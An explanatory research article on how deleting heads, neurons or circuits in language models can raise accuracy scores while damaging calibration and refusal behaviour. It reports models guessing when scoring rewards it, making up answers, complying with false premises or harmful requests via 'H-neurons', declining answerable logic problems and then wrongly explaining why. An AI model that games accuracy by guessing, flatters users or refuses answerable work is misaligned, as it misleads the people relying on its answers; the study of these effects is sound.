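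Evidence for the first reason comes from measuring how each head affects the model's uncertainty. The usual measure is the entropy of the output probabilities:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token, and it rises as the probability spreads out. Most heads in GPT-2 Small lower entropy, as expected of parts that help pick the next word. The clearest exception is head 7 of layer 10, which raises it. This head also stands out for reducing the model's overconfidence, while most heads increase it. (The paper's text gives the opposite direction for overconfidence at one point, but the figure beside it and the rest of the argument support a reduction.) McDougall and colleagues warn that the better calibration could be a by-product of correcting bad copies.

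The order in which heads develop during training is some evidence for the copying explanation. Dahiya and Blondin tested versions of Pythia 160M saved at different points in training. After 2,000 of 143,000 steps, the model chose the right name in 31.7% of sentences, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Its loss on ordinary text was falling steadily at the time, so the problem was not visible in the overall training curve.

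At that point, a group of heads was already making the repeated name more likely by copying it. The head that would later suppress that name gave its second mention less than 1% of its attention. A thousand steps later it gave 85%, and accuracy was recovering. Dahiya and Blondin then put the fully trained head's weights into the early model and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose to 68.7%, which shows that the missing suppression was a large part of the problem.

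Copying came before suppression, which fits the idea that suppression develops to correct copying, but Dahiya and Blondin say they don't know why copying came first. The order could also depend on what the training text contains.

A suppression head can work without responding to an earlier head's mistake. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes very small models in which a copying head and a suppression head work in parallel, so the suppression head can't receive the copying head's output. The paper concludes that the suppression head makes small adjustments that calibrate the copying head. Correcting copies and limiting confidence may be much the same thing in practice, since models often become overconfident by strongly predicting a copy.

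### Larger models

Suppression heads also exist in larger models, but each one seems to have less effect. In Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, McDougall and colleagues found heads that suppress copies on ordinary text. These heads affected the logits much less than those in GPT-2 or Pythia, possibly because suppression is spread across more heads in larger models. On the naming task, the Llama heads didn't divide into some that raise the right name and others that lower it, so the larger models appear to do the task differently.

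If suppression is spread across many heads, deleting one should change little and may not produce the large gain seen in GPT-2 Small's naming circuit. Deleting several at once could still have a large effect.

### Entropy neurons

Entropy neurons in the last layer lower the model's confidence without targeting a particular token, unlike suppression heads, which lower a particular token's logit. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how entropy neurons do this.

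Entropy neurons first attracted attention because they seemed to have no purpose. A last-layer neuron adds its vector to the residual stream just before the model computes the logits, so its most obvious effect would be to raise some logits and lower others. Entropy neurons hardly do this, yet their weights are unusually large. This suggests that they do something useful, because training constantly shrinks weights that don't improve the model's predictions.

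In GPT-2 Small, the output matrix, $W_U$, turns a stream of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Its singular value decomposition has about a dozen input directions with singular values close to zero, so anything a neuron adds along those directions barely reaches the logits. But it does make the stream larger, so the final layer normalisation shrinks everything else more, which lowers the model's confidence.

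Suppose the stream has size $S$ and a neuron adds a vector of length $a$ along an ignored direction, at right angles to the rest of the stream. Each logit then becomes

$$z_i' = \frac{S}{\sqrt{S^2+a^2}}\;z_i$$

All the logits shrink by the same factor, so their order stays the same and the most likely token doesn't change. The gaps between the logits get smaller, which makes the probabilities more even.

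In this example with three possible tokens, the neuron shrinks the logits by a third. The last two columns give the log loss when the first or the second token is correct.

| | Logits | Probabilities | Loss if first is correct | Loss if second is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | 6, 3, 0 | 95.0%, 4.7%, 0.2% | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| With the neuron | 4, 2, 0 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | 0.14 | 2.14 |

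The neuron raises the loss by 0.09 when the model's first choice is right and lowers it by 0.91 when the second token is correct. If those are the only two outcomes, the neuron lowers the average loss whenever the first choice is wrong more than about 9% of the time. Without the neuron, the model assigns a 5% probability to its first choice being wrong, so the neuron helps if the model is moderately overconfident and hurts if the 5% is accurate.

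To test whether real entropy neurons work through the rescaling, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activation at its average and measured the change in loss, first letting the scale change in response and then holding it at its original value. The two results were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small but differed greatly for six entropy neurons. In some cases, most of the effect disappeared when the scale could not change.

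The researchers found similar neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, rescaling accounted for about 80% of the neurons' effect. In Pythia and Google's Gemma 2B it accounted for only 30% to 40%, so the account above describes some models much better than others.

### What an entropy neuron does on real text

One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small is number 2378 in the last layer. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average value, which they call clipping, and compared the loss on each token before and after. The neuron slightly raised the loss on correct predictions and lowered it on confident but wrong ones. In one passage containing the token "Mes", for example, the model wrongly gave a high probability to "otherapy" as the next token, and the neuron reduced the loss from that error. Clipping the strongest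 entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern.

Repeated text produced a much larger effect. The researchers gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of web text, then the same 100 tokens again. During the second copy, the model can predict each token by looking back at the first copy, so it becomes very confident, and neuron 2378 becomes more active. When the researchers clipped the neuron's activation to its average from the first copy, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%.

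The repetition in this artificial text never breaks off, so lowering confidence mostly increases the model's loss. In ordinary text, however, a contract may repeat a clause word for word and then change the date. A model that gave the old date almost all of the probability would have a very large loss at that token. Stolfo and colleagues obtained consistent results with naturally occurring repeated phrases in web text.

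Entropy neurons don't all push in the same direction, however. Clipping two of the others during the repetition raised the entropy slightly.

The same experiment also shows that deleting one part of a model can make another less active. Induction heads continue repeated sequences. Stolfo and colleagues disabled one in layer 5 by making it attend only to the first token, and the activation of neuron 2378, six layers later, fell substantially. Disabling two more induction heads brought the neuron almost back to its level during the first copy of the sequence. Deleting an induction head may therefore also change how the model limits its confidence.

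### Token frequency neurons

A model can also lower its confidence by relying more on how common each token is. With no other information, the best prediction gives each token a probability equal to its share of the training text. Stolfo and colleagues observed that Pythia 410M's predictions move closer to these shares when the model is less certain.

They then found neurons that control this movement, which they named token frequency neurons. If $f_i$ is the share of token $i$ in the training text, such a neuron changes the logits roughly as follows:

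$$z_i' = z_i+\alpha\,v_i,\qquad v_i=\ln f_i-\overline{\ln f}$$

where $\overline{\ln f}$ is the average of $\ln f$ over the vocabulary and $\alpha$ depends on how active the neuron is. A positive $\alpha$ favours common tokens, and a negative one favours rare tokens.

One of these neurons, number 417 in layer 23, makes Pythia less confident and brings its predictions closer to the token frequencies, but unexpectedly does so by suppressing common tokens. According to the researchers, the model already predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies, so suppressing them brings its predictions closer to the true frequencies. As with the entropy neurons, the lower confidence increases the loss on correct predictions.

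Deleting an ideal entropy neuron can't change an accuracy score, because the neuron shrinks all the logits equally and so doesn't affect which token ranks first. A token frequency neuron changes each logit by a different amount, so deleting it can turn a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, particularly when a rare word and a common word have similar logits.

### Removing the step that entropy neurons rely on

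If entropy neurons work through the final rescaling, removing that step should disable all of them. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed this and every other rescaling step from the GPT-2 family to make the models easier to analyse. They replaced each division by the stream's current size with division by a fixed number, one step at a time, and trained the models briefly throughout so the weights could adjust.

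In GPT-2 Medium, they looked at the three strongest entropy neurons. Fixing these at their average activation raised the loss in the original model and had no effect in the altered one. The altered model was also more confident. The entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its expected calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints 0.0019 for the original model, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020, so a zero seems to have slipped in.)

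After extra training, GPT-2 Medium without its rescaling had a log loss of 2.764 on held-out web text, which is better than the original's 2.815. The improvement came from the extra training, because a model that had the same training but kept its rescaling reached 2.739. Comparing the altered model only with the original would have made removing the rescaling look beneficial.

GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family, changed much more. Its average log loss on the Pile, a broad collection of text, rose from 2.44 to 130, while the median barely changed, from 1.01 to 1.09. Only three passages caused the jump in the average, so an accuracy score would hardly have changed. Those passages contained characters that hadn't appeared in the text used for the extra training, and the altered model gave them such a low probability that the loss on a single token reached 5 million.

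The failure of the entropy neurons is probably not the only cause of the overconfidence. Baroni and colleagues consider the increase too large for that failure alone to explain, and suggest that other parts of the network may also have relied on the rescaling. The evidence that the three entropy neurons stop working without the rescaling is much stronger.

Entropy neurons also fail to explain why a model's confidence often changes when developers train it further to turn it into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) identified ten entropy neurons in each model and found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, had nearly the same ones as their further-trained versions, with nearly the same properties.

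All these results concern the probabilities a model computes, which users seldom see. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that the work on entropy neurons doesn't address how a model arrives at the confidence it states in words, such as "I'm 90% sure". Deleting an entropy neuron could make the computed probabilities too extreme without changing those statements.

### Ten questions with the same number of right answers

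Deleting a part that lowers a model's confidence can change its probabilities without changing its accuracy. For example, a model might answer ten two-option questions and get eight right, giving each chosen answer a probability of 0.80. Without that part, it chooses the same answers but gives each a probability of 0.95.

| | Intact | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Log loss on each right answer | 0.22 | 0.05 |
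| Log loss on each wrong answer | 1.61 | 3.00 |
| Average log loss | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.15 |

The intact model is perfectly calibrated, since it is 80% confident and gets eight of ten answers right. The altered model is 95% confident but still gets only eight right. Its loss is lower on the eight right answers but nearly twice as high on the two wrong ones, so its average loss is higher.

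The intact model's confidence is also the best it could have chosen. If a model is right with frequency $A$ and always reports confidence $q$, its average log loss is

$$L(q)=-A\ln q-(1-A)\ln(1-q)$$

This function has its minimum at $q=A$, the only point where its slope is zero. Training on log loss therefore rewards any part that brings confidence closer to the true success rate, even if the part never changes an answer. This is why a network can contain parts that look useless or harmful on an accuracy test.

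The change would matter to anyone who relies on the model's confidence. Suppose a clinic has a doctor check every answer with a confidence below 0.90. The doctor would check all ten answers before the deletion but none afterwards, so the two mistakes would not be caught.

Deleting a part of this kind can raise a benchmark score if the model draws its answers at random according to their probabilities. The intact model picks its preferred option 80% of the time, so it scores 0.80 on average on the eight questions where that option is right and 0.20 on the other two. Its expected accuracy is $0.8\times0.80+0.2\times0.20=68\%$. After the deletion, it picks its preferred option 95% of the time, and its expected accuracy rises to $0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.05=77\%$.

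The score rises nine points, although the deletion adds no knowledge and leaves the model badly calibrated. The deletion is also unnecessary, because setting the intact model to always choose its most likely option would raise its score to 80%. Park and colleagues used random sampling to choose the model's words in the competition problems where deleting heads seemed to help, so extra confidence could also explain those gains.

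### Whether the deleted heads were of this kind

In GPT-2 Small, deleting heads can strengthen the model's preference for the right answer on one task but worsen its predictions on ordinary text. The gains in the benchmark studies may have had another cause. Researchers deleted heads from SmolLM3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 without assuming anything about what the heads did, and a suppression head can't be identified from accuracy alone.

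The size of the models doesn't rule out this explanation. SmolLM3 is smaller than Llama 2 7B, which contains both suppression heads and entropy neurons. But the suppression heads in Llama 2 were weak, and a 13-point gain in arithmetic from deleting three such heads would be surprising.

This explanation is less likely for some of the other gains because of where the deleted layers were. Suppression heads can act only after the model has begun to form a prediction, and the known examples are mostly in late layers, as are entropy neurons. Deleting layer 3 of Llama 3.1 8B raised its score on hard word problems by 20 points but didn't directly remove either kind of component. Deleting a model's last layer would be different, because that would remove every entropy neuron.

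A suppression head makes a token less likely if it has already appeared in the prompt. In the sum 23 + 19 = 42, the answer contains a 2 that is also in the question, so a suppression head could make the right answer less likely if SmolLM3 reads numbers digit by digit. If the three deleted heads were suppressing copies, the 131 extra correct answers should come mostly from sums like this one, rather than sums like 23 + 45 = 68, where the answer shares no digits with the question. Someone could check this with the existing test questions.

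## Parts that make a model decline to answer

A model that is unsure can decline to answer, for example by writing "I don't know" or by pointing out that a passage doesn't contain the information. Some parts of a model affect how confident it is in an answer, and others affect whether it answers. Deleting a part that makes a model decline can raise its accuracy, because most tests score declining as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

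Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 15 wrong, and declines the other 25. Someone deletes the part that makes it decline, so it guesses on those 25 questions and gets 5 of them right.

| | Intact | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 65 |
| Wrong | 15 | 35 |
| Declined | 25 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 65% |
| Share of given answers that are right | 80% | 65% |
| Right minus wrong | 45 | 30 |

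Accuracy rises by five points, but the number of incorrect answers more than doubles. The usual checks for luck would not reveal this increase. On 1,000 questions with the same proportions, 50 results would change from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, so McNemar's test would give overwhelming evidence of a gain. The gain would also recur on held-out questions.

Whether the deletion did harm depends on what a wrong answer costs. If a right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs $L$ points, the deletion changes the total by $5-20L$, which is positive only if $L$ is below 0.25. In general, a guess with probability $p$ of being right is worth making if

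$$p-(1-p)L>0,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

When wrong answers cost nothing, any guess is worth making.

The gain in accuracy also depends on the form of the questions. Guessing blindly on 25 true-or-false questions would add 12.5 right answers on average. Guessing on 25 questions with four options would add about 6, and guessing on 25 questions that ask for people's birthdays would add less than 0.1.

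### Why most benchmarks reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a test that gives points only for right answers never rewards declining. Whatever a model believes about a question, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so giving that answer has an expected score above zero, while declining scores zero. The best strategy is therefore always to answer, even with a 1% chance of being right.

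Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors, so a made-up answer may score higher than "I don't know".

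They were concerned that developers choose between models by comparing such scores. A search that tries hundreds of deletions and keeps the one with the highest accuracy selects in the same way, so it will favour any deletion that makes the model guess at questions it would otherwise decline.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the paper in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested GPT-5-mini with a prompt that told it to make its best guess because only right answers would earn credit.

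| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

With the ordinary prompt, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess raised its accuracy by 5.8 points and its error rate by 55.9 points, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right. A deletion that stopped GPT-5-mini from declining to answer could have much the same effect, which would look like a gain of about six points if only accuracy were reported.

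The reverse experiment made models decline more often. Four leading models of the time answered every SimpleQA question twice, and each then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the model declined. Accuracy fell in all four models, but the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones rose. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while its right-minus-wrong score rose from 5 to 28 points, because it gave about 7 fewer right answers and about 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

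Kalai and colleagues propose removing the reward for guessing by stating the scoring rule in each question. For example, if a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. With the rule stated, the double-answer method raised all four models' scores at each of the four penalties tested, including zero, where it picked the better of the two answers and never declined. Without the method, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

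According to the paper, users rarely state a penalty for mistakes, so tests that state one are less like ordinary use. Sorting replies into right, wrong and declined also leaves no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1923".

### Features for known and unknown names

Research on how models recognise names suggests that declining to answer depends on particular parts of the model, and isn't simply what a model does when no answer stands out. A single deletion might therefore stop a model from declining.

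In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to study what makes a model decline to answer. These are separately trained networks that express the residual stream as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. A single direction often corresponds to something recognisable in the text.

The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each direction in the dictionary, the researchers compared how often it was active on known and unknown names. They scored each direction by the category in which it separated the two groups least well, and chose the directions with the highest scores.

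One direction was active on known names of all four kinds, such as "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". Another was active on unknown names, such as the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and the made-up film "20 Angry Men". In the 2-billion-parameter model, the separation between known and unknown names improved up to about layer 9 and then levelled off.

The researchers found these directions in the version of Gemma 2 trained only to predict text, then tested them in the chat version, which Google had also trained to decline some questions. Adding the unknown-name direction to the stream made the smaller chat model decline almost every question about unknown names, and even decline to say where LeBron James was born.

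To delete the direction, they altered every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W - d\,d^{\top}W$$

where $d$ is the unknown-name direction, scaled to length 1. Every head and neuron stays in place, but none of them can write anything along $d$. The altered model declined far fewer questions about unknown names. Similar interventions had weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

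Most of the new answers were probably wrong, since the model had failed on every fact tested about these names. When the researchers strengthened the known-name direction instead, the model described Wilson Brown as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

The unknown-name direction triggers refusals, and strengthening it also reduced later heads' attention to the name. Those heads normally fetch facts about the name, so deleting the direction might change how the model looks up facts as well as how often it declines. Because the direction already existed in the text-prediction model, Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training repurposed an existing ability.

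*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their account, the features that lead the model to decline are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. A familiar name can therefore keep the model from declining even when it doesn't know the answer.

### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

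Directions in the residual stream don't show which heads and feed-forward blocks are responsible for declining. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, searched for them in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. (This is a different group from the one that deleted heads from SmolLM3.) They used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets:

- KUQ, which includes questions that nobody can answer, such as unsolved problems.
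- SQuAD 2.0, which asks about a passage that may not contain the answer.
- MuSiQue, which requires facts from several documents, one of which may be missing.

They measured a model's preference between answering and declining before it wrote anything. They listed 17 tokens that begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "Cannot", and called this set $\mathcal{A}$. All other tokens form the set $\mathcal{C}$. The commit-abstain margin for question $x$ is

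$$\Delta(x)=\max_{t\in\mathcal{C}}z_t(x)-\max_{t\in\mathcal{A}}z_t(x)$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$. If the strongest answering token has a logit of 12 and the strongest refusal token has a logit of 10, the margin is 2 and the model starts to answer. The sign of the margin matched what the intact models went on to write in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions were replies that began as an answer and then turned into a refusal.

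The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. But on average, 27% of the unanswerable questions still had a margin of zero or higher.

To find the parts behind the margin, the researchers adapted the gates that Nam and colleagues had used to sort attention heads. They added gates for feed-forward blocks and kept the opposing pushes on the gates, but changed the goal of the training. The gates now learn to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, by minimising

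$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{x}s_x\,\Delta(x\mid G)$$

where $B$ is the number of questions in a batch, $s_x$ is +1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one, and $G$ is the set of gates. A part whose gate stays open despite a push to close it counts as promoting commitment. A part whose gate stays closed despite a push to open it counts as promoting abstention.

The second rule seems backwards, since it labels parts as promoting abstention when switching them off improves the margin. A part gets this label if it adds more to the margin on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. In the paper's example, a part adds 0.3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones, so it gets the abstention label even though it pushes towards answering in both cases. The labels are therefore weak evidence of what a part does, and the interventions described below matter more.

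The circuit contained 2.0% to 11.8% of each model's heads and feed-forward blocks, with a median of 5.2%. About a quarter of its parts were feed-forward blocks. The researchers gated only 72 to 87 promising candidates per model, which limited the circuit's size, but allowing up to four times as many candidates in three models added at most three parts. They also kept only parts that got the same label in at least eight of ten training runs.

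Commitment parts tended to come earlier in the network than abstention parts. In the first 80% of the layers, they outnumbered abstention parts in all ten models, by an average of 1.8 to 1. But the difference in position was sometimes small. In Gemma 3 4B, abstention parts came later on average by only 2% of the network's depth.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues then progressively deleted parts of each kind, starting with those that had the strongest gating scores. The table shows the average result of deleting all of them. The first two columns show the share of all test questions on which the decision changed. The last column shows the change in AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one.

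| Parts deleted | From declining to answering | From answering to declining | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 17.1% | 7.8% | −0.03 |
| Commitment | 31.7% | 3.4% | −0.17 |

Deleting either the abstention parts or the commitment parts made models answer more often on average, but the researchers explain the two results differently. Without the abstention parts, the models still ranked questions about as well as before, but the margin rose above zero for many questions they had been declining. Without the commitment parts, the models became much worse at telling the two kinds of question apart. The AUROC of Qwen 3.5 4B fell from 0.73 to 0.40, which is worse than chance. Deleting the same number of random parts lowered AUROC by about 0.07 on average.

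Deleting abstention parts has very different effects across models. Four of the ten models declined more often afterward. Most of the average effect comes from Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 mini, which switched from declining to answering on 53% and 45% of questions. In the other eight models, about 9% of questions switched in each direction, so the changes nearly cancel out.

The result for commitment parts is more consistent, since nine of the ten models answered more often without them. But a reply counts as an answer if its first token is outside the list of 17, even if the rest is nonsense. Deleting parts that a model relies on heavily to answer could make it produce nonsense, so some of the 31.7% may not be real answers.

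When the researchers multiplied the output of abstention parts by up to 3, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7% on average, and the share of answerable questions that they declined rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening the commitment parts instead made the models answer more questions of both kinds. Both effects appeared in all ten models, so they support the labels "abstention" and "commitment" better than the results of deleting the parts do.

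A search for deletions that raise accuracy could find parts of either kind. Deleting the commitment parts of Llama 3.1 8B made it switch from declining to answering on 60% of test questions, and it almost never switched the other way. If even a small share of the new answers were right, its accuracy score could rise even though it had become worse at recognising questions it couldn't answer.

### Neurons that make a model comply

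Deleting other parts seems to have the opposite effect, making a model less willing to go along with a question. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that are active when a model makes up an answer. They asked each of six models trivia questions ten times and collected 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. For each neuron $j$, they then measured its share of the feed-forward block's output at the words that gave the answer:

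$$\text{share}_j=\frac{\lVert h^{(j)}\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where $h$ is the block's whole output and $h^{(j)}$ is the vector that neuron $j$ adds.

They trained a classifier to predict from these shares whether an answer was false, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights, less than 0.1% of each model's total, are the H-Neurons, for "hallucination". On new trivia questions, the classifiers identified false answers with 70% to 84% accuracy, versus 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

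To test what the neurons do, the researchers multiplied their activations by a factor between 0, which deletes them, and 3. They then measured how far each model went along with four kinds of prompt:

- Questions with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers.
- Passages with false information, such as a made-up claim about Marie Curie.
- A user who objects to a correct answer.
- Requests for harmful instructions.

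Suppressing the neurons generally made the models comply less with all four, and strengthening them made the models comply more. The pattern had exceptions, especially at intermediate factors. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect a general tendency to give people what they ask for, and that making up an answer is one form of it.

They warn that simply suppressing neurons isn't enough to control made-up answers without making a model less helpful. To account for helpfulness when choosing neurons, they set the strength of the penalty partly by how well each model still answered trivia questions with the chosen neurons suppressed. This steered the choice away from sets of neurons that the models need to answer trivia.

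*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma, and found a smaller effect. Suppressing nine neurons in Gemma lowered its trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. The drop was statistically significant, but suppressing random neurons from the same layers also lowered accuracy, to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may not depend on which neurons the researchers chose.

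The 2.4-point drop is hard to interpret because the scoring counts an explicit refusal as a wrong answer. Gemma may have lost some knowledge, or it may have declined more often. Cavus and colleagues did not test general abilities after the intervention, and they call such a test the most important next step.

They also tested whether the effect is specific to these neurons, and the evidence suggests it isn't. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 neurons they found in Gemma had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron that the search had not selected. Repeating the search on resampled data often gave a different list, and no neuron appeared on the lists for all three sets. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, a sparse classifier keeps one more or less arbitrarily. The search can therefore find some neurons that have an effect and miss others, so deleting the ones it finds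 may leave close substitutes in place.

### The same change as a gain or a loss

Whether a deletion looks like an improvement can depend on the test. The table shows how several scores change if a model starts answering questions it used to decline and otherwise stays the same.

| Test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro or SimpleQA, scored by accuracy | Rises or stays the same |
| SimpleQA, scored by right minus wrong | Falls unless more than half of the new answers are right |
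| WildBench | May rise even if the new answers contain errors |
| SQuAD 2.0 | May rise on answerable questions, falls on unanswerable ones |
| KUQ's unanswerable questions, scored by how many the model declines | Falls |
| BBQ, a test of social bias | Falls where the right answer is that nobody can tell |

Even on a single benchmark, the same change in score can count as an improvement or a loss. Gao and colleagues used FaithEval to measure how readily models accept false information in a passage. They took accuracy as the measure of compliance, so they treated a drop in accuracy as an improvement. Someone using FaithEval to test how well models follow a passage would count the same drop as a loss.

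### When declining is a mistake

Some refusals are unnecessary, and deleting a part that causes them would be a real improvement. The ten models in the Commit-Abstain study declined about a third of the questions that had an answer, though they may not have been able to answer all of these from the information available.

A prompt can also make a model decline to answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 1,000 logic problems from two datasets that asked whether a conclusion was true or false. Each problem had a definite answer. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. GPT-5.4-nano's score on one dataset fell from 61.9% to 23.2%.

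The word's meaning made little difference. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often. One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

The researchers then repeated the problems on which the models had chosen "Unknown", this time without that option. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Yet in at least 94.6% of cases, when asked why they had chosen "Unknown", the models answered that the problem itself was unanswerable.

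Under right-minus-wrong scoring, these refusals were a mistake, because answering 100 such problems would give 66 right answers and 34 wrong ones. Answering is worthwhile as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1.9 times the reward for a right one. If the penalty were three times the reward, declining would have been better on average.

A model could score 66% without knowing two thirds of the answers. It could solve 32% of the problems and toss a coin for the rest, in which case it would have been right to answer "Unknown" to the other 68%. Ling and colleagues used a separate model to read the reasoning that the models wrote before choosing "Unknown". It found the correct conclusion in 40.6% of cases and a wrong one in 37.4%. This is only weak evidence that the models had usually worked out the answer, although the separate model made many mistakes.

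The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice questions. Adding an "Unknown" option to four sets of four-option questions lowered accuracy by at most 4.2 points, and often by less than one. Unnecessary refusals of this kind are therefore unlikely to explain large gains on ordinary multiple-choice tests.

Ling and colleagues trace the choice of "Unknown" on logic problems to later layers, which override a correct answer that the middle layers still carry. These later layers resemble the late abstention parts in the Commit-Abstain Circuit. Deleting such parts might recover some correct answers, but Ling and colleagues deleted nothing in their ten experiments. They recovered the answers by removing the "Unknown" option from the prompt.

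Researchers can also make a model's refusals more accurate without deleting any of its parts. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide whether a model should answer, based on how much each part in the model's circuit contributes to the margin. The classifier was right on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% when the researchers used the sign of the margin. It cut the share of answerable questions declined from 32.0% to 12.7%. A classifier that used the same number of parts from outside the circuit was right on only 69.4%, so the circuit's parts carry useful information about when to decline, and deleting them would remove that information.

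## Whether deleted parts had functions the benchmark did not measure

SmolLM3 got better at arithmetic when researchers deleted three of its heads. It's tempting to conclude that the heads had some other job, by reasoning like this:

1. Training keeps the parts of a model that lower its loss.
2. The three heads were still in the model when training ended.
3. Deleting them raised the arithmetic score.
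4. The heads must therefore do something useful that the arithmetic test doesn't measure.

The conclusion could be true, but it doesn't follow. Training might keep the useful parts and also leave some useless or harmful ones in place. The meaning of "useful" also changes during the argument. A part that lowers the training loss is useful for predicting text, which isn't always what users want from a model. The argument also depends on the gain being real, and small gains can come from chance or from the format of the answers.

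### What training can and can't remove

Training repeatedly computes how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then changes all the weights slightly. It never deletes a head to test whether the model does better without it.

Multiply a head's output by a number $g$, so that $g=1$ leaves the head as it is and $g=0$ deletes it, and let $L(g)$ be the training loss. Training can shrink or enlarge the head's output by changing its output matrix. If training has settled at a minimum, then

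$$L'(1)=0\quad\text{and}\quad L(g)\ge L(1)\ \text{ for } g \text{ close to } 1.$$

This doesn't show what happens at $g=0$, when the head is deleted. Suppose the loss is 2.00 with the head, 2.03 with its output halved, and 1.98 without it. Deleting the head would improve the model, but training in small steps won't remove it, because the loss rises before it falls as the head's output shrinks.

A neuron in the last layer can't get stuck in this way, if we ignore the final rescaling. Its output feeds directly into the logits, so every logit changes linearly with $g$. Log loss is a convex function of the logits, so its graph against $g$ never bends downwards, and any flat point on it is a lowest point. If the slope is zero at $g=1$, deleting the neuron can't reduce the training loss.

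Parts in earlier layers have no such guarantee, because deleting them changes what all the later layers compute. Layer 3 of Llama 3.1 8B, whose deletion helped with hard word problems, comes before most of the model.

Measurements differ on whether the deleted parts had been helping the model predict text. Truncating a matrix made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting text like its training data, while deleting layers made Lucie 7B better at predicting ordinary text.

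### A harmful part with no other job

It's hard to rule out a hidden function in a language model, because there is always another task to test. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a tiny network with only one task, playing the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm built the network, selecting only for game score. The finished network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play.

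The researchers then silenced the network's nodes one at a time. Silencing either of two nodes raised the average score, which suggests that both had been lowering it. These nodes can't have been serving another task, because evolution had selected only for the score. The transformer that Naim and colleagues trained only to fit straight-line functions also had layers that made its predictions worse.

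A harmful part can survive because another part makes up for it. When Fakhar and Hilgetag silenced many combinations of nodes and averaged the effects, they found that a different node was the most harmful. This node was an input, and its connection to node 0 caused the harm.

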